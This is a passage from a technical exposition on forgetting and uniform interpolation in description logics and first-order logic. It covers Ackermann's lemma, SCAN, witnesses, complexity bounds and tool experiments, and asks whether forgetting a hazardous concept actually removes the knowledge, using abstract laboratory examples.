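The correct result, ∃R.⊤, requires only one neighbour because ALC cannot count neighbours, as in the example of the mother of two children. Lutz and Wolter prove the corresponding result for an axiom in *Foundations for Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting in Expressive Description Logics*, where forgetting B in A ⊑ ∃r.B ⊓ ∃r.¬B gives A ⊑ ∃r.⊤.

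In an ontology, the false result can spread. Suppose an axiom requires every mixed store to contain something hazardous and something non-hazardous:

MixedStore ⊑ ∃contains.Hazardous ⊓ ∃contains.¬Hazardous.

Replacing Hazardous with either ⊤ or ⊥ gives MixedStore ⊑ ⊥, which means there are no mixed stores. If the ontology also lists a particular mixed store, the replacement makes the ontology contradictory, so every sentence follows from it.

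Literal removal can also add a falsehood, but only if we leave negations in front of complex descriptions. For example, ¬∃storedWith.Hazardous describes a sample stored with nothing hazardous. Replacing Hazardous with ⊤ gives ¬∃storedWith.⊤, which describes a sample stored with nothing at all. A sample stored with one harmless bottle and nothing else fits the first description but not the second. If we first move the negation inward, the description becomes ∀storedWith.¬Hazardous. Literal removal then replaces ¬Hazardous with ⊤ and gives ∀storedWith.⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, the correct result.

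### Too strong and too weak

Both shortcuts fail, in opposite directions, on the description D = (A ⊔ ∃R.¬B) ⊓ ∀R.(B ⊔ C). The symbol to forget is now B, and A, B and C are again Certified, Hazardous and Labelled, with storedWith as the role R. CForget gives A ⊔ ∃R.C, which means that the sample is certified or is stored with something labelled.

For Boole's formula we calculate:

- With ⊤ for B: (A ⊔ ∃R.⊥) ⊓ ∀R.⊤, which is A.
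- With ⊥ for B: (A ⊔ ∃R.⊤) ⊓ ∀R.C.

Joining them gives A ⊔ (∃R.⊤ ⊓ ∀R.C). This is too strong because it requires an uncertified sample to have at least one neighbour and *all* its neighbours to be labelled. Literal removal gives (A ⊔ ∃R.⊤) ⊓ ∀R.(⊤ ⊔ C), which is equivalent to A ⊔ ∃R.⊤. This is too weak because an uncertified sample needs only some neighbour, labelled or not.

Two uncertified samples serve as countermodels. Sample 1 has two neighbours, one hazardous and unlabelled, the other non-hazardous and labelled. Sample 2's only neighbour is unlabelled.

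| Description | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D | fits | cannot fit |
| Boole's formula: A ⊔ (∃R.⊤ ⊓ ∀R.C) | does not fit | does not fit |
| Literal removal: A ⊔ ∃R.⊤ | fits | fits |
| Correct result: A ⊔ ∃R.C | fits | does not fit |

Sample 1 fits D because one neighbour is non-hazardous and each neighbour is hazardous or labelled. Boole's formula wrongly excludes it because it has an unlabelled neighbour. Sample 2 cannot fit D. If its only neighbour is hazardous, the sample has no non-hazardous neighbour, and if not, that neighbour is neither hazardous nor labelled. Literal removal wrongly admits this sample.

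In ALC, the shortcuts always err in these directions, provided that negations stand directly in front of concept names. Let X′ be the correct result of forgetting a concept name in X. If a thing fits the version of X with ⊤, it fits X once we put everything in the forgotten concept. It then fits X′ too, and it already did before the change, because X′ does not contain that concept. The same argument with ⊥ shows that Boole's formula implies X′. Literal removal, for its part, only ever replaces something with ⊤, so X implies its result. That result does not contain the forgotten concept, so X′ implies it as well. Hence

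Boole's formula ⊑ X′ ⊑ literal removal.

This argument, which is ours, lets us avoid the normal form in easy cases. We compute both shortcuts and use a reasoning program to check whether the results are equivalent. If they are, both are correct. For example, when we forget Professor in Student ⊓ (Master ⊔ PhD) ⊓ ∃supervised.Professor, both give Student ⊓ (Master ⊔ PhD) ⊓ ∃supervised.⊤. For D the results are not equivalent, so we need the normal form.

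### Checks with an ordinary reasoner

If a program forgets B in a description X and returns Y, an implementer can test Y with any reasoner that decides whether one description implies another.

The **soundness** check tests whether X ⊑ Y. For ALC descriptions, this settles whether Y adds anything that does not follow from X. If X ⊑ Y does not hold, a tableau reasoner will have constructed a countermodel, such as sample 1, that shows where the error lies. The check cannot detect lost knowledge, because ⊤ passes, or a program that does nothing, because X itself passes.

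One check is to search Y for the name B. If B does not occur, Y is independent of it. The search does not test whether Y is otherwise correct, and it can reject a result that contains B but is independent of it, such as C ⊓ (B ⊔ ¬B). To test independence directly, one can replace B in Y with a new name B\*, giving Y\*, and check whether Y and Y\* are equivalent. If they are, Y implies Y\*, which does not contain B. The result of forgetting B in Y is therefore implied by Y and implies Y\*, so Y is equivalent to a description without B.

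A text search can miss a formula's dependence on a single fact. It does not find P(a) in ∀x P(x), although P(a) follows from it. Using the reasoner to check whether P(a) follows would catch this case, but would miss the dependence of ∃x P(x) on P(a). A complete test applies Lin and Reiter's preparation to Y, then checks whether the versions with P(a) true and P(a) false are equivalent. In first-order logic, however, no program can decide this equivalence in every case.

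**Preserved consequences.** This test generates descriptions E without B and checks whether X ⊑ E and Y ⊑ E, which should always give the same answer. For D, choosing E = A ⊔ ∃R.C exposes the error in literal removal, because D implies this description and A ⊔ ∃R.⊤ does not. Testing only descriptions without restrictions would miss the error, because ⊤ is the only one without B that D implies. For a forgotten fact P(a), we have to adjust the test sentences first. Lin and Reiter proved, as Eiter and Kern-Isberner report, that the old and new theories agree on every sentence in which we have replaced each P(t) with P(t) ∧ t ≠ a. For example, "some sample is hazardous" becomes "some sample other than *a* is hazardous".

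One disagreement proves an error, but agreement on a sample proves only that the sampled consequences survived, out of infinitely many.

We can check a small description exhaustively. D has restrictions only one level deep, and forgetting does not add levels, so we only need to consider whether a sample and its neighbours are in A and in C. The sample can be of four kinds, depending on whether it is in A and whether it is in C. Each of these four kinds may or may not occur among its neighbours, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities, and so 4 × 16 = 64 cases in total. For each case, we use the reasoner to check whether some such sample can fit D, and whether one can fit the proposed result. If the answers agree in all 64 cases, the result is correct. With one more level of restrictions, the same count gives 4 × 2⁶⁴ cases, about 74 quintillion, so in practice we have to go back to sampling cases.

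A whole ontology has no such limit on depth. Lutz and Wolter call two TBoxes *inseparable* for a set of symbols if they imply the same axioms in those symbols. A correct result must be inseparable from the original TBox for the symbols that remain. An algorithm can decide the closely related question of whether adding axioms to a TBox creates new consequences in its old vocabulary, but the known bound on its running time is doubly exponential, and ordinary reasoners do not include it.

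Small test cases may also miss errors that appear only in very large results. Wang and colleagues published an algorithm in 2010 meant to compute exact results for whole ALC TBoxes. Lutz and Wolter showed that it was incorrect. Its output was at most doubly exponential in the size of the input, but they proved that for some TBoxes even the shortest correct result is triply exponential.

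## Whole theories: when a result exists and how it is computed

A single ALC description always has a finite result of forgetting, but the result for a whole theory may need infinitely many sentences or may not be expressible in the theory's own logic. Every general method must therefore fail on some inputs or use symbols from a richer language.

### Quantifying over a predicate

To forget a predicate P in a first-order sentence φ, we write ∃P φ, "φ is true for some choice of P". Ordinary quantifiers range over things, but this one ranges over sets of things, or over relations if P takes two arguments. Logicians call such a formula *second-order*. For the first two of the laboratory's rules, with the predicates shortened to A, H and B, it is

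∃H [∀x (A(x) → H(x)) ∧ ∀x (H(x) → B(x))].

If some set H includes all of A and lies inside B, then A lies inside B. Conversely, if A lies inside B, we can choose A itself as H. The formula is therefore equivalent to ∀x (A(x) → B(x)), which does not contain H.

∃P φ always meets the two conditions for forgetting. The proof is the same as for Boole's formula, with all possible choices of P in place of the two truth values.

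Finding a first-order formula equivalent to ∃P φ is called *second-order quantifier elimination* in automated reasoning. The resulting formula may contain an equals sign even if φ does not. In an example from Wernhard (2026), forgetting P in "something is P and something is not P" leaves ∃x ∃y x ≠ y, which means "there are at least two things". If a theory has only one-place predicates and no function symbols, elimination always succeeds, by a method that Heinrich Behmann published in 1922. Wilhelm Ackermann showed in 1935 that elimination cannot always succeed for first-order logic in general.

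### Results that no sentence can express

Suppose that P is a strict order in which everything has a successor:

- Nothing stands in the relation P to itself.
- If P(x, y) and P(y, z), then P(x, z).
- For every x there is some y with P(x, y).

This is impossible in a finite domain. From any starting point we can always move to a successor, but we can never return to a thing we have visited, so we would run out of things. But every infinite domain has such an order. Forgetting P therefore leaves "the domain is infinite".

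No single first-order sentence is true in exactly the infinite domains. The proof uses the *compactness theorem*, by which a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one. If σ were such a sentence, we could form a set from ¬σ and the sentences "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things", and so on. Any finite part of this set would be true in some large enough finite domain, so the whole set would have a model. That model would have to be finite because of ¬σ and infinite because of the other sentences, which is impossible.

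The infinite list "at least two things, at least three things, …" does express that the domain is infinite, so a result exists in this example, but only as an infinite theory. Zhang and Zhou (2010), in *Forgetting Revisited*, obtain the same list by forgetting a relation that behaves like "is followed by" among the natural numbers. They also give an example in which even an infinite theory is not enough. In laboratory terms, suppose a relation pairs the hazardous things one-to-one with the harmless things, with none left over. Forgetting the pairing leaves "there are as many hazardous things as harmless ones". For finite numbers, one sentence for each n expresses this, "there are at least n hazardous things exactly if there are at least n harmless ones". But first-order logic cannot distinguish between infinite sizes. A domain with countably many hazardous things and uncountably many harmless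 ones satisfies the same sentences as a domain with countably many of each, but only the second allows a pairing.

Lin and Reiter defined forgetting through models, so their operation has no first-order result in this example. Zhang and Zhou call it *strong forgetting* and propose *weak forgetting* instead, using the four conditions they had earlier set for modal logic. Its result is the set of all first-order consequences that are independent of P. Delgrande later defined forgetting the same way. The result always exists, because a set of consequences is a theory. The two operations agree when the strong result is expressible in first-order logic. Otherwise, weak forgetting also admits every structure that satisfies the same first-order sentences as some model of the strong result, such as the domain with uncountably many harmless things.

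Someone who reasons only in first-order logic loses nothing by this. But we can know that the result exists without knowing how to write it down. A theorem prover could list the consequences that don't mention P one by one, but in general there is no way to tell when the list is sufficient. One of Zhang and Zhou's propositions also needs correcting. It puts ∃P in front of each sentence of a theory separately, which would lose the rule that samples with agent A need a cabinet. The quantifier has to go in front of the conjunction of all the sentences.

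### Ackermann's lemma

An occurrence of P is *positive* if it stands under an even number of negations and *negative* if it stands under an odd number. The left side of an arrow counts as a negation. Let G(x) be a formula without P, and let F be a formula whose quantifiers do not bind any other free variables of G. Write F[P/G] for the result of replacing every P(t) in F with G(t). Ackermann's lemma has two forms:

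1. If P occurs only positively in F, then ∃P [∀x (P(x) → G(x)) ∧ F] is equivalent to F[P/G].
2. If P occurs only negatively in F, then ∃P [∀x (G(x) → P(x)) ∧ F] is equivalent to F[P/G].

If P is a relation, x stands for several variables. In the second form, P must include everything in G. Making P smaller can never make F false, because P occurs only negatively in F. So if any choice of P works, the smallest permitted one, G, works too. The same argument works in reverse for the first form, where G is the largest permitted choice. The laboratory's two rules already fit the second form, with A as G and ∀x (H(x) → B(x)) as F.

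Most theories need preparation first. Wernhard works through a case that we can read as follows. Every sample is in cabinet *a* or cabinet *b*, and nothing is in cabinet *c*:

- ∀x (Sample(x) → (In(x, a) ∨ In(x, b)))
- ∀x ¬In(x, c)

To forget In, we rewrite the second sentence as ∀x ∀y (In(x, y) → y ≠ c). It now has the shape that the first form requires, with y ≠ c as G. The other sentence contains In only positively, so we can replace In(x, a) with a ≠ c and In(x, b) with b ≠ c:

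∀x (Sample(x) → (a ≠ c ∨ b ≠ c)).

If there are any samples, *a* and *b* are not both names for cabinet *c*. This follows from the original, since otherwise every sample would be in a cabinet that contains nothing.

We could also use the second form, but then we need a formula that describes which cabinet each sample is in. The theory does not specify this, so we introduce a *Skolem function* s, where s(x) is the cabinet of x. After applying the lemma, we have to remove s. This works here and gives the same result, but it is not always possible.

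The DLS algorithm, named after Patrick Doherty, Witold Łukaszewicz and Andrzej Szałas, automates these steps. It moves negations inward and tries to rearrange the sentence into a disjunction of parts A ∧ B, where P is only positive in A and only negative in B. It then tries both forms of the lemma on each disjunct separately. DLS reports failure if it cannot separate the positive from the negative occurrences, or if it cannot remove the Skolem functions. The separation fails for the strict order because the second condition, written as a clause, is ¬P(x, y) ∨ ¬P(y, z) ∨ P(x, z), and its universal quantifiers bind variables that the positive and negative occurrences share.

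### SCAN

SCAN eliminates predicates by a form of first-order resolution. Dov Gabbay and Hans Jürgen Ohlbach introduced it in 1992, not knowing that Ackermann had found the method in 1935. To forget P, SCAN proceeds as follows:

1. Write the theory as clauses, with Skolem functions in place of existential quantifiers.
2. From C ∨ P(s) and D ∨ ¬P(t), derive C ∨ D ∨ s ≠ t. If a clause contains both P(s) and P(t), also add a copy with s ≠ t in place of P(t).
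3. Choose a literal with P in some clause. When every clause that step 2 can derive from that literal is present or redundant, delete the chosen clause. Repeat until P is gone.
4. Try to turn the Skolem functions back into existential quantifiers.

The inequality s ≠ t covers the case where the two literals concern different things. Suppose that sample *a* is hazardous if it contains agent A, and that some alarm is on if sample *b* is hazardous. The clauses are ¬A(a) ∨ H(a) and ¬H(b) ∨ On(s), where s is a Skolem constant for the alarm. SCAN derives ¬A(a) ∨ On(s) ∨ a ≠ b and deletes both original clauses. Replacing s with an existentially quantified variable gives (A(a) ∧ a = b) → ∃x On(x), which means that if *a* and *b* are the same sample and it contains agent A, then some alarm is on. This is Wernhard's example with laboratory predicates.

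SCAN may never finish. For the strict order, the third condition becomes P(x, f(x)), where f(x) is a successor of x. Resolving this with the second condition gives P(x, f(f(x))), then P(x, f(f(f(x)))), and so on. Each of these resolves with ¬P(x, x), so SCAN derives x ≠ f(x), x ≠ f(f(x)), and so on without end. The whole list is still correct, because a function that never leads back to its starting point exists only in an infinite domain. Wernhard's general theorem states that if SCAN does not postpone any necessary step forever, the clauses that remain in the limit, before Skolem functions are removed, are equivalent to the original with P quantified away. Ackermann accepted such infinite sets as results.

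A single extra fact can make SCAN terminate. *Computing Witnesses Using the SCAN Algorithm (Extended Preprint)* (Achammer, Hetzl and Schmidt, 2025) gives a set of clauses that can be read as a theory about rooms. Room *a* is contaminated, room *c* is not, and contamination spreads from any room *u* to any room *v* unless there is a barrier from *u* to *v*. The extra fact, a fourth clause, is that there is a barrier from *a* to every room. Forgetting "contaminated" then leaves only this fourth clause and *a* ≠ *c*. SCAN also derives "there is a barrier from *a* to *v*, or *v* is contaminated", but discards it because it follows from the fourth clause.

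If the fourth clause is removed, the result, by our own calculation, is that no route without barriers leads from *a* to *c*. Expressing this takes one sentence for routes of one step, another for routes of two steps, and so on. By the same compactness argument as before, no finite list is enough, so SCAN cannot stop, whatever order it works in.

### Witnesses

Achammer and colleagues extend SCAN so that it also returns a *witness*, a first-order formula α such that substituting α for the forgotten predicate P in φ gives a formula equivalent to ∃P φ. For example, suppose sample *a* is hazardous and everything hazardous needs a cabinet, H(a) ∧ ∀x (H(x) → B(x)). Forgetting H leaves B(a). One witness is x = a, under which *a* is the only hazardous thing. Another is B(x), under which everything that needs a cabinet is hazardous. Ackermann's lemma already gives a witness, G, but ordinary SCAN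 returns only the result of forgetting.

The extended algorithm, WSCAN, records every step of a terminating SCAN run, then works backwards through the steps. P no longer occurs in the last set of clauses, so any formula is a witness for that set. At each step, WSCAN turns a witness for the clauses after the step into a witness for the clauses before it. Adding a resolvent does not change what the clauses mean, so the witness can stay the same. If the step deleted a clause, the witness may have to change so that it satisfies that clause too.

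The newer version, *Computing Witnesses Using the SCAN Algorithm* (Achammer, Hetzl and Schmidt, 2026), describes the witnesses using fixpoints, finds first-order witnesses for more SCAN runs, and outlines how to include reasoning about equality. The GAPT software package includes a prototype. The method cannot find a first-order witness for every formula that has a first-order result, because some of these formulas have no such witness.

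With a witness, we can prove that a forgetting program's result is correct, instead of only testing it on a sample of consequences. Suppose a program outputs ψ, which does not contain P, as the result of forgetting P in φ, and also supplies a formula α as a candidate witness. We then need to prove only two ordinary first-order implications, that φ implies ψ and that ψ implies φ[P/α]. The first shows that ψ adds nothing to φ, and the second shows that ψ keeps every consequence of φ without P, because φ[P/α] implies ∃P φ, which implies all of them. This use of witnesses is our suggestion. For the theory about rooms, x = a is a suitable α.

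### An endless chain in an ontology

For an ontology, the usual goal is a uniform interpolant, but even a very small ontology may not have one. Suppose that every culture in the laboratory is alive, and that everything alive descends from something alive:

- Culture ⊑ Alive
- Alive ⊑ ∃descendsFrom.Alive

With shorter names, these are A ⊑ B and B ⊑ ∃R.B. If we forget B, we must still preserve A ⊑ ∃R.⊤, A ⊑ ∃R.∃R.⊤, A ⊑ ∃R.∃R.∃R.⊤ and so on without end. *Practical Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting for ALC TBoxes* (Ludwig and Konev, 2014) uses a slightly larger version of this example, in which everything in B is also in C.

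No finite ALC ontology is enough. Suppose that T′ uses only A and R, follows from the two axioms, and has at most n nested restrictions in any description. Then T′ is true throughout any chain of more than n steps that starts with a culture, contains no other culture, and then ends. From the first member, a description with n nested restrictions cannot reach the end, so T′ holds there as it would in an endless chain, which the two axioms permit. From any later member, the rest is a finite chain without cultures, which the axioms also permit. But the culture at the start has only finitely many ancestors in a row, so T′ does not imply all the required axioms.

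A *greatest fixpoint* makes the result finite. The concept νX.∃R.X is the largest class X in which every member has an R-neighbour that is also in X. To find it, we can start with everything, remove the things without an R-neighbour, then remove those whose neighbours have all gone, and continue until nothing more has to go. What remains are the things from which an endless chain begins. The result of forgetting B is then the single axiom

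A ⊑ νX.∃R.X.

Andreas Nonnengart and Szałas generalised Ackermann's lemma to produce such results. In their version, G may contain P, as long as P occurs only positively in G. The axiom B ⊑ ∃R.B has this form, so we can replace B in A ⊑ B with the fixpoint.

The fixpoint is slightly stronger than the infinite list of axioms, because a culture with lines of descent of every finite length but no endless one would satisfy the list and violate the fixpoint. No ALC axiom can express this difference, just as no first-order sentence could express the missing pairing in Zhang and Zhou's example.

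Standard reasoning programs and OWL do not support fixpoints, so Koopmann and Schmidt (2014), in *Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting for ALC Ontologies with ABoxes*, also allow helper symbols, which they call *definers*. Their method puts a definer inside each restriction and then resolves on the symbol to forget. In our example it goes as follows:

1. Replace B ⊑ ∃R.B with B ⊑ ∃R.D and D ⊑ B.
2. Resolve on B. From A ⊑ B and B ⊑ ∃R.D we get A ⊑ ∃R.D. From D ⊑ B and B ⊑ ∃R.D we get D ⊑ ∃R.D.
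3. Delete the axioms that contain B, which leaves A ⊑ ∃R.D and D ⊑ ∃R.D.

Because D occurs in its own definition, the method can't remove it with Ackermann's lemma as it normally would. We must either replace D with a fixpoint or keep it. When two restrictions on the same role interact, the method adds a definer for the combination, whereas CForget handles such interactions by pushing universal restrictions into existential ones. The n initial definers have at most 2ⁿ combinations, so the method always terminates.

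If D is kept, anyone who guesses that it means "alive" recovers the original axiom about living things, because D ⊑ ∃R.D is that axiom with the concept renamed.

Ludwig and Konev instead limit the depth, the number of nested restrictions. Their algorithm can preserve all consequences up to a chosen depth, but it may have to derive deeper ones to do so. For example, suppose that A ⊑ ∃r.C, that everything in C has an s-neighbour, and that nothing outside B has one. Then C lies inside B, so A ⊑ ∃r.B, which has depth one. When forgetting C, the algorithm reaches this conclusion only through a clause of depth two. Lutz and Wolter proved a bound on the depth that a uniform interpolant needs if one exists, so with a large enough limit the algorithm always finds it. However, the bound is doubly exponential, and Ludwig and Konev set no limit in their experiments.

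### Knowledge that ALC cannot keep

A uniform interpolant preserves only what the chosen logic can express. *On Concept Forgetting in Description Logics with Qualified Number Restrictions* (Zhao and Schmidt) contrasts it with a *semantic solution*, which corresponds to Lin and Reiter's definition. Suppose every leaking sample is stored with something hazardous, and every cleared sample is stored only with things that are not hazardous. If we forget storedWith, the uniform interpolant in ALC states that no sample is both leaking and cleared. The semantic solution adds that if there is a leaking sample, there is something hazardous somewhere. ALC cannot express "somewhere", so the uniform interpolant omits this condition.

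Sakr and Schmidt, in *Fine-Grained Forgetting for the Description Logic ALC*, built a tool that shows the user what such an omission contains. Consider shelves with markers, where everything to the left of a marker is hazardous and everything to the right is not:

Marker ⊑ ∀left.Hazardous ⊓ ∀right.¬Hazardous.

It follows that nothing can be both to the left of one marker and to the right of another. This constraint does not mention hazards, but ALC cannot express it either, so the uniform interpolant in ALC is empty. Sakr and Schmidt's tool first produces Marker ⊑ ∀left.D₁, Marker ⊑ ∀right.D₂ and D₁ ⊓ D₂ ⊑ ⊥, which together keep the constraint. It then moves axioms with two or more definers on the left, such as the last one, into a separate set, and the user can add some of them back. If the separate set is empty, the uniform interpolant has lost nothing.

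### How hard the problem is

Lutz and Wolter proved that deciding whether an ALC ontology has a uniform interpolant for a given set of symbols is *2-EXPTIME-complete*. This means the problem can be solved in doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for an input of size n, and is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within that limit. Their procedure for computing the interpolant takes triple exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm can avoid this in every case, because some interpolants are triple exponentially long.

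Zhao and Schmidt list the known results for EL, which has neither negation nor disjunction. Deciding whether a uniform interpolant exists is easier in EL than in ALC (it is EXPTIME-complete), but the interpolants can still be triple exponential in size. For semantic solutions, no algorithm can decide existence in EL or ALC. A uniform interpolant may not exist even when the ontology has no circular definitions. Ludwig and Konev give an EL ontology of three non-circular axioms that has no uniform interpolant in ALC for one choice of symbols.

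With fixpoints, Koopmann and Schmidt's method always finds a finite result, whose size is at most doubly exponential rather than triply exponential. Ignoring constants, for n = 3 a double exponential is 2 to the power of 2³, or 256, and a triple exponential is 2²⁵⁶, which has 78 digits.

### Statements about individuals

Facts about particular things cause a further difficulty. In an example adapted from Koopmann and Schmidt, a laboratory has two tanks, *a* and *b*:

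- Contaminated ⊑ ∀drainsInto.(Hazardous ⊓ Labelled)
- *a* drains into *b*, and *a* is next to *b*.
- *b* is not both contaminated and hazardous.

If *a* is contaminated, then *b* is hazardous, so *b* is not contaminated. Forgetting Hazardous must therefore preserve "*a* is not contaminated or *b* is not contaminated", along with the rule that contaminated tanks drain only into labelled things. An ordinary ABox cannot express this "or", because each of its statements describes one individual or one link between two individuals.

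The disjunction cannot be replaced by a finite ALC description of *a* alone. For any concept E, if *a* is contaminated, then *b* is uncontaminated and is either in E or outside it. So *a* is uncontaminated, or drains into something uncontaminated in E, or is next to something uncontaminated outside E. Each E gives a different ALC statement about *a*, and no finite ALC ABox implies them all.

Koopmann and Schmidt solve the problem with a *nominal*, a concept {b} whose only member is *b*. They can then state that *a* is uncontaminated or drains into something that is both uncontaminated and in {b}. This works when the facts link the individuals by a chain of roles. Otherwise, the method derives whatever ordinary ALC statements the disjunction helps to prove, then drops the disjunction. Wang, Wang and colleagues had earlier included individuals in their work on ALC ontologies, but according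 to Koopmann and Schmidt, that earlier approach cannot compute the right result for every ABox.

### What the tools achieve

Ludwig and Konev tested a Java prototype on small and medium-sized ontologies from BioPortal, a biomedical repository, and on the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI), which defines more than 60,000 terms. They removed axioms outside ALC, kept all roles, and forgot randomly chosen concept names. They did 100 runs per ontology in each setting and limited each run to 60 minutes of processor time.

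The prototype's success rate depended greatly on how many names it had to forget. When it had to forget ten names, it succeeded in at least 83% of runs on every ontology. When it had to forget all but five, it succeeded every time on nine ontologies and never on seven others. On the full NCI, it succeeded in 99% of runs when forgetting 25 names, but in only 23% when keeping five and 1% when keeping ten.

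To investigate the failures, Ludwig and Konev removed the axioms that made definitions unfold to more than three nested restrictions. The success rate for keeping five names rose from 23% to 82% on NCI, and from 2% to 85% on a much smaller ontology of drug interactions. The reduced NCI ontology still had over 53,000 concept names, so nesting depth seems to matter more than ontology size.

They also compared successive versions of NCI to find which consequences had changed. For each of 108 pairs, they kept every role and every concept name that both versions contained, and forgot the rest. The prototype finished 93% of the runs that looked for knowledge added in the newer version and 97% of those that looked for knowledge lost from the older one. These rates are high partly because new versions of NCI appear often and change gradually, so few names had to be forgotten. They do not show that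 the tool can reduce NCI to a small vocabulary.

Koopmann and Schmidt tested their method on nine ontologies that included facts about individuals, forgetting roles as well as concepts. For each ontology, they did 350 runs in which every symbol had a 10% chance of being forgotten and 350 in which it had a 90% chance. Based on the average of their timeout rates, about 96% of runs succeeded at the 10% setting and about 82% at the 90% setting.

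The failures were concentrated in a few ontologies. With a 90% chance of forgetting, six of the nine had no timeouts, but one, CTX, timed out in 91.7% of runs. CTX has only a few hundred general axioms, whereas the largest ontology, with 1,991 general axioms and 17,223 facts, never timed out. In most failed runs on CTX, a handful of symbols caused the timeout and the others were forgotten quickly. Koopmann and Schmidt suggest keeping one or two such symbols where the application allows it.

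The theoretical obstacles rarely appeared in the tests. Only three of the nine ontologies produced circular definers, which occurred in 7.2% of those ontologies' results. The method had to remove disjunctions about individuals in about a quarter of all cases, and it never needed a nominal. But the ontologies contained few links between individuals, so the tests provide little evidence about densely connected data such as patient records.

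Zhao and Schmidt's method handles a richer logic, with nominals and with restrictions that count neighbours, but it forgets only concept names. It succeeded in more than 90% of tests on a large collection of biomedical ontologies. Only 13.2% of these successes were semantic solutions, so the rest may not preserve everything a stronger logic could express. Sakr and Schmidt report that their tool was faster in two evaluations than Lethe, which they describe as the state of the art. Their tool first computes an intermediate ontology in a new language, and they attribute the speed to this language, which lets the tool avoid some of Lethe's time-consuming operations.

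| Experiment | What the tool had to forget | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and Konev, NCI | all but 5 concept names | 23% |
| Ludwig and Konev, NCI | 25 concept names | 99% |
| Ludwig and Konev, pairs of NCI versions | concept names missing from the other version | 93% and 97% |
| Koopmann and Schmidt, nine ontologies | about 10% of concepts and roles | about 96% |
| Koopmann and Schmidt, nine ontologies | about 90% of concepts and roles | about 82% |
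| Zhao and Schmidt, biomedical ontologies | concept names | over 90% |

The rates can't be used to rank the tools, because the tools differ in what they can forget and in which symbols their results may contain. Koopmann and Schmidt also chose ontologies that they could test in reasonable time. Still, all the experiments suggest that real ontologies are usually far from the worst case, especially when only a few symbols must be forgotten, as is usual when removing a hazardous concept from a large ontology.

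Such a person would not choose the symbols at random, however. The names related to one hazard probably occur in each other's definitions, so forgetting them together may be harder than forgetting the same number of unrelated names. Ludwig and Konev tested one deliberate choice by forgetting 45 concepts that grouped other concepts in part of a lipid ontology. The computation took 192 seconds, but the ontology grew from 593 axioms to 3,415, and its longest axiom grew from 50 symbols to 283.

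## What hazardous knowledge survives the forgetting of a concept

A forgetting tool that succeeds returns a theory without the hazardous symbol, but the hazard may still be there. Delgrande lists security and privacy among the possible uses of forgetting, because it gives a formal account of *predicate hiding*, the practice of concealing a predicate from a theory's users. As a safety measure, forgetting depends on a short argument:

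1. The hazardous knowledge in a theory is its knowledge about one symbol, H.
2. After we forget H, the theory gives no information about H.
3. Therefore the hazardous knowledge is gone.

Premise 2 is true. Let F be the result of forgetting H, and suppose that F implies some sentence about H. Since F does not contain H, a model of F remains a model whatever we count as H. The sentence must therefore hold for every choice of H, so F implies the same sentence with any other concept, such as "green thing", in place of H. The only sentences about H that follow from F are logical truths, such as H ⊑ H, and weaker versions of what F implies without H.

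The argument leaves out the other guarantee of forgetting, that every consequence that doesn't mention H remains. That guarantee helps a designer who wants a smaller theory, but it works against someone who wants to remove knowledge. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on premise 1.

### The same content without the name

Let H be a hazardous class of things, A and B two ordinary properties, and M a class of methods. The ontology contains two axioms, where ≡ means that two concepts have the same members:

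- H ≡ A ⊓ B
- H ⊑ ∃madeBy.M

Forgetting H leaves

A ⊓ B ⊑ ∃madeBy.M.

The name H is gone, but anyone who wants something with properties A and B can still find out which methods make it. The rule linking those properties to the methods is now easier to find, because deriving it used to take two axioms. The ontology has lost only the information that such things count as H. A user who asks how to make an H gets no answer, unless they know from elsewhere that an H is anything with properties A and B.

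The same rule would survive even if the ontology contained only A ⊓ B ⊑ H in place of the full definition H ≡ A ⊓ B. H is a middle term here, like *h* in the laboratory's theory T, and forgetting preserves what a middle term connects. The content disappears only if H connects nothing. For example, if H ⊑ ∃madeBy.M were the only axiom, forgetting H would leave an empty ontology. Premise 1 is therefore true of a theory that links its recipes only to names and contains no other conditions for identifying what the names stand for.

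Hazardous knowledge also survives forgetting when the hazard has a second name. In *Towards Practical Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting for ALC TBoxes*, Ludwig and Konev consider the axioms A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C ⊓ ∃r.B. Forgetting B from these axioms has no finite result in ALC. If we add the synonym D ≡ B, forgetting B has the finite result A ⊑ D and D ⊑ C ⊓ ∃r.D, which is the original ontology with B renamed to D.

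### One definition restores the theory

These examples follow from a general fact. Suppose an ontology O implies H ≡ C, where the concept C does not contain H, and let F be the result of forgetting H in O. Then F together with the single sentence H ≡ C is equivalent to O.

Our proof uses only the definition of forgetting. O implies both F and H ≡ C. For the other direction, take any axiom of O and replace H with C throughout. The new sentence follows from O, because H and C have the same members. It does not contain H, so it also follows from F. Adding H ≡ C to F lets us put H back in place of C, which gives the original axiom. The same proof works in propositional and first-order logic.

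Replacing H with C throughout O also computes F. Any model of the rewritten ontology becomes a model of O if we interpret H as exactly the members of C, so the rewritten ontology keeps every consequence of O that doesn't mention H. A defined concept is therefore easy to forget, because a finite result always exists without fixpoints or helper symbols, but forgetting also removes the least in these cases.

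*On Forgetting in Tractable Propositional Fragments* (2015) points out that if a formula implies two definitions of a letter in terms of the same other letters, it also implies that the two are equivalent. This equivalence does not contain the letter, so it survives forgetting, and someone who knows either definition can restore the original formula.

Programs that count the models of a formula use the same fact. *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026) describes how such a program can eliminate a defined letter without changing the number of models, because the remaining letters fix its value. The program can also list or sample the models of the original formula if it can compute the values of the eliminated letters from the rest.

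The laboratory's theory T has six models, but only five assignments to *a*, *b* and *c* remain after we forget *h*. The number falls because T does not define *h*, which can have either value when *a* is false and *b* and *c* are true. Suppose that the laboratory adds *b* → *h*, so that only hazardous samples need a sealed cabinet. T then implies *h* ↔ *b* (*h* and *b* have the same truth value) and has five models. Forgetting *h* still gives (*a* → *b*) ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*), as it did before the addition.

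Someone who sees only this result cannot tell which of the two theories the laboratory had. Forgetting therefore protects the connection between the symbol and the rest of the theory. How useful this protection is depends on how hard the connection is to guess or look up. If a textbook defines the hazard, forgetting its name gives almost no protection.

### Testing for a definition first

Before forgetting a hazardous concept, we should therefore find out whether the ontology defines it. Searching for an axiom of the form H ≡ C is not enough, because a definition can follow from several axioms together. In an example from Jung and colleagues, parents are exactly the people with a child, and also exactly the fathers and mothers. Fathers are men, mothers are women, and no man is a woman. None of these axioms defines Mother, but together they imply

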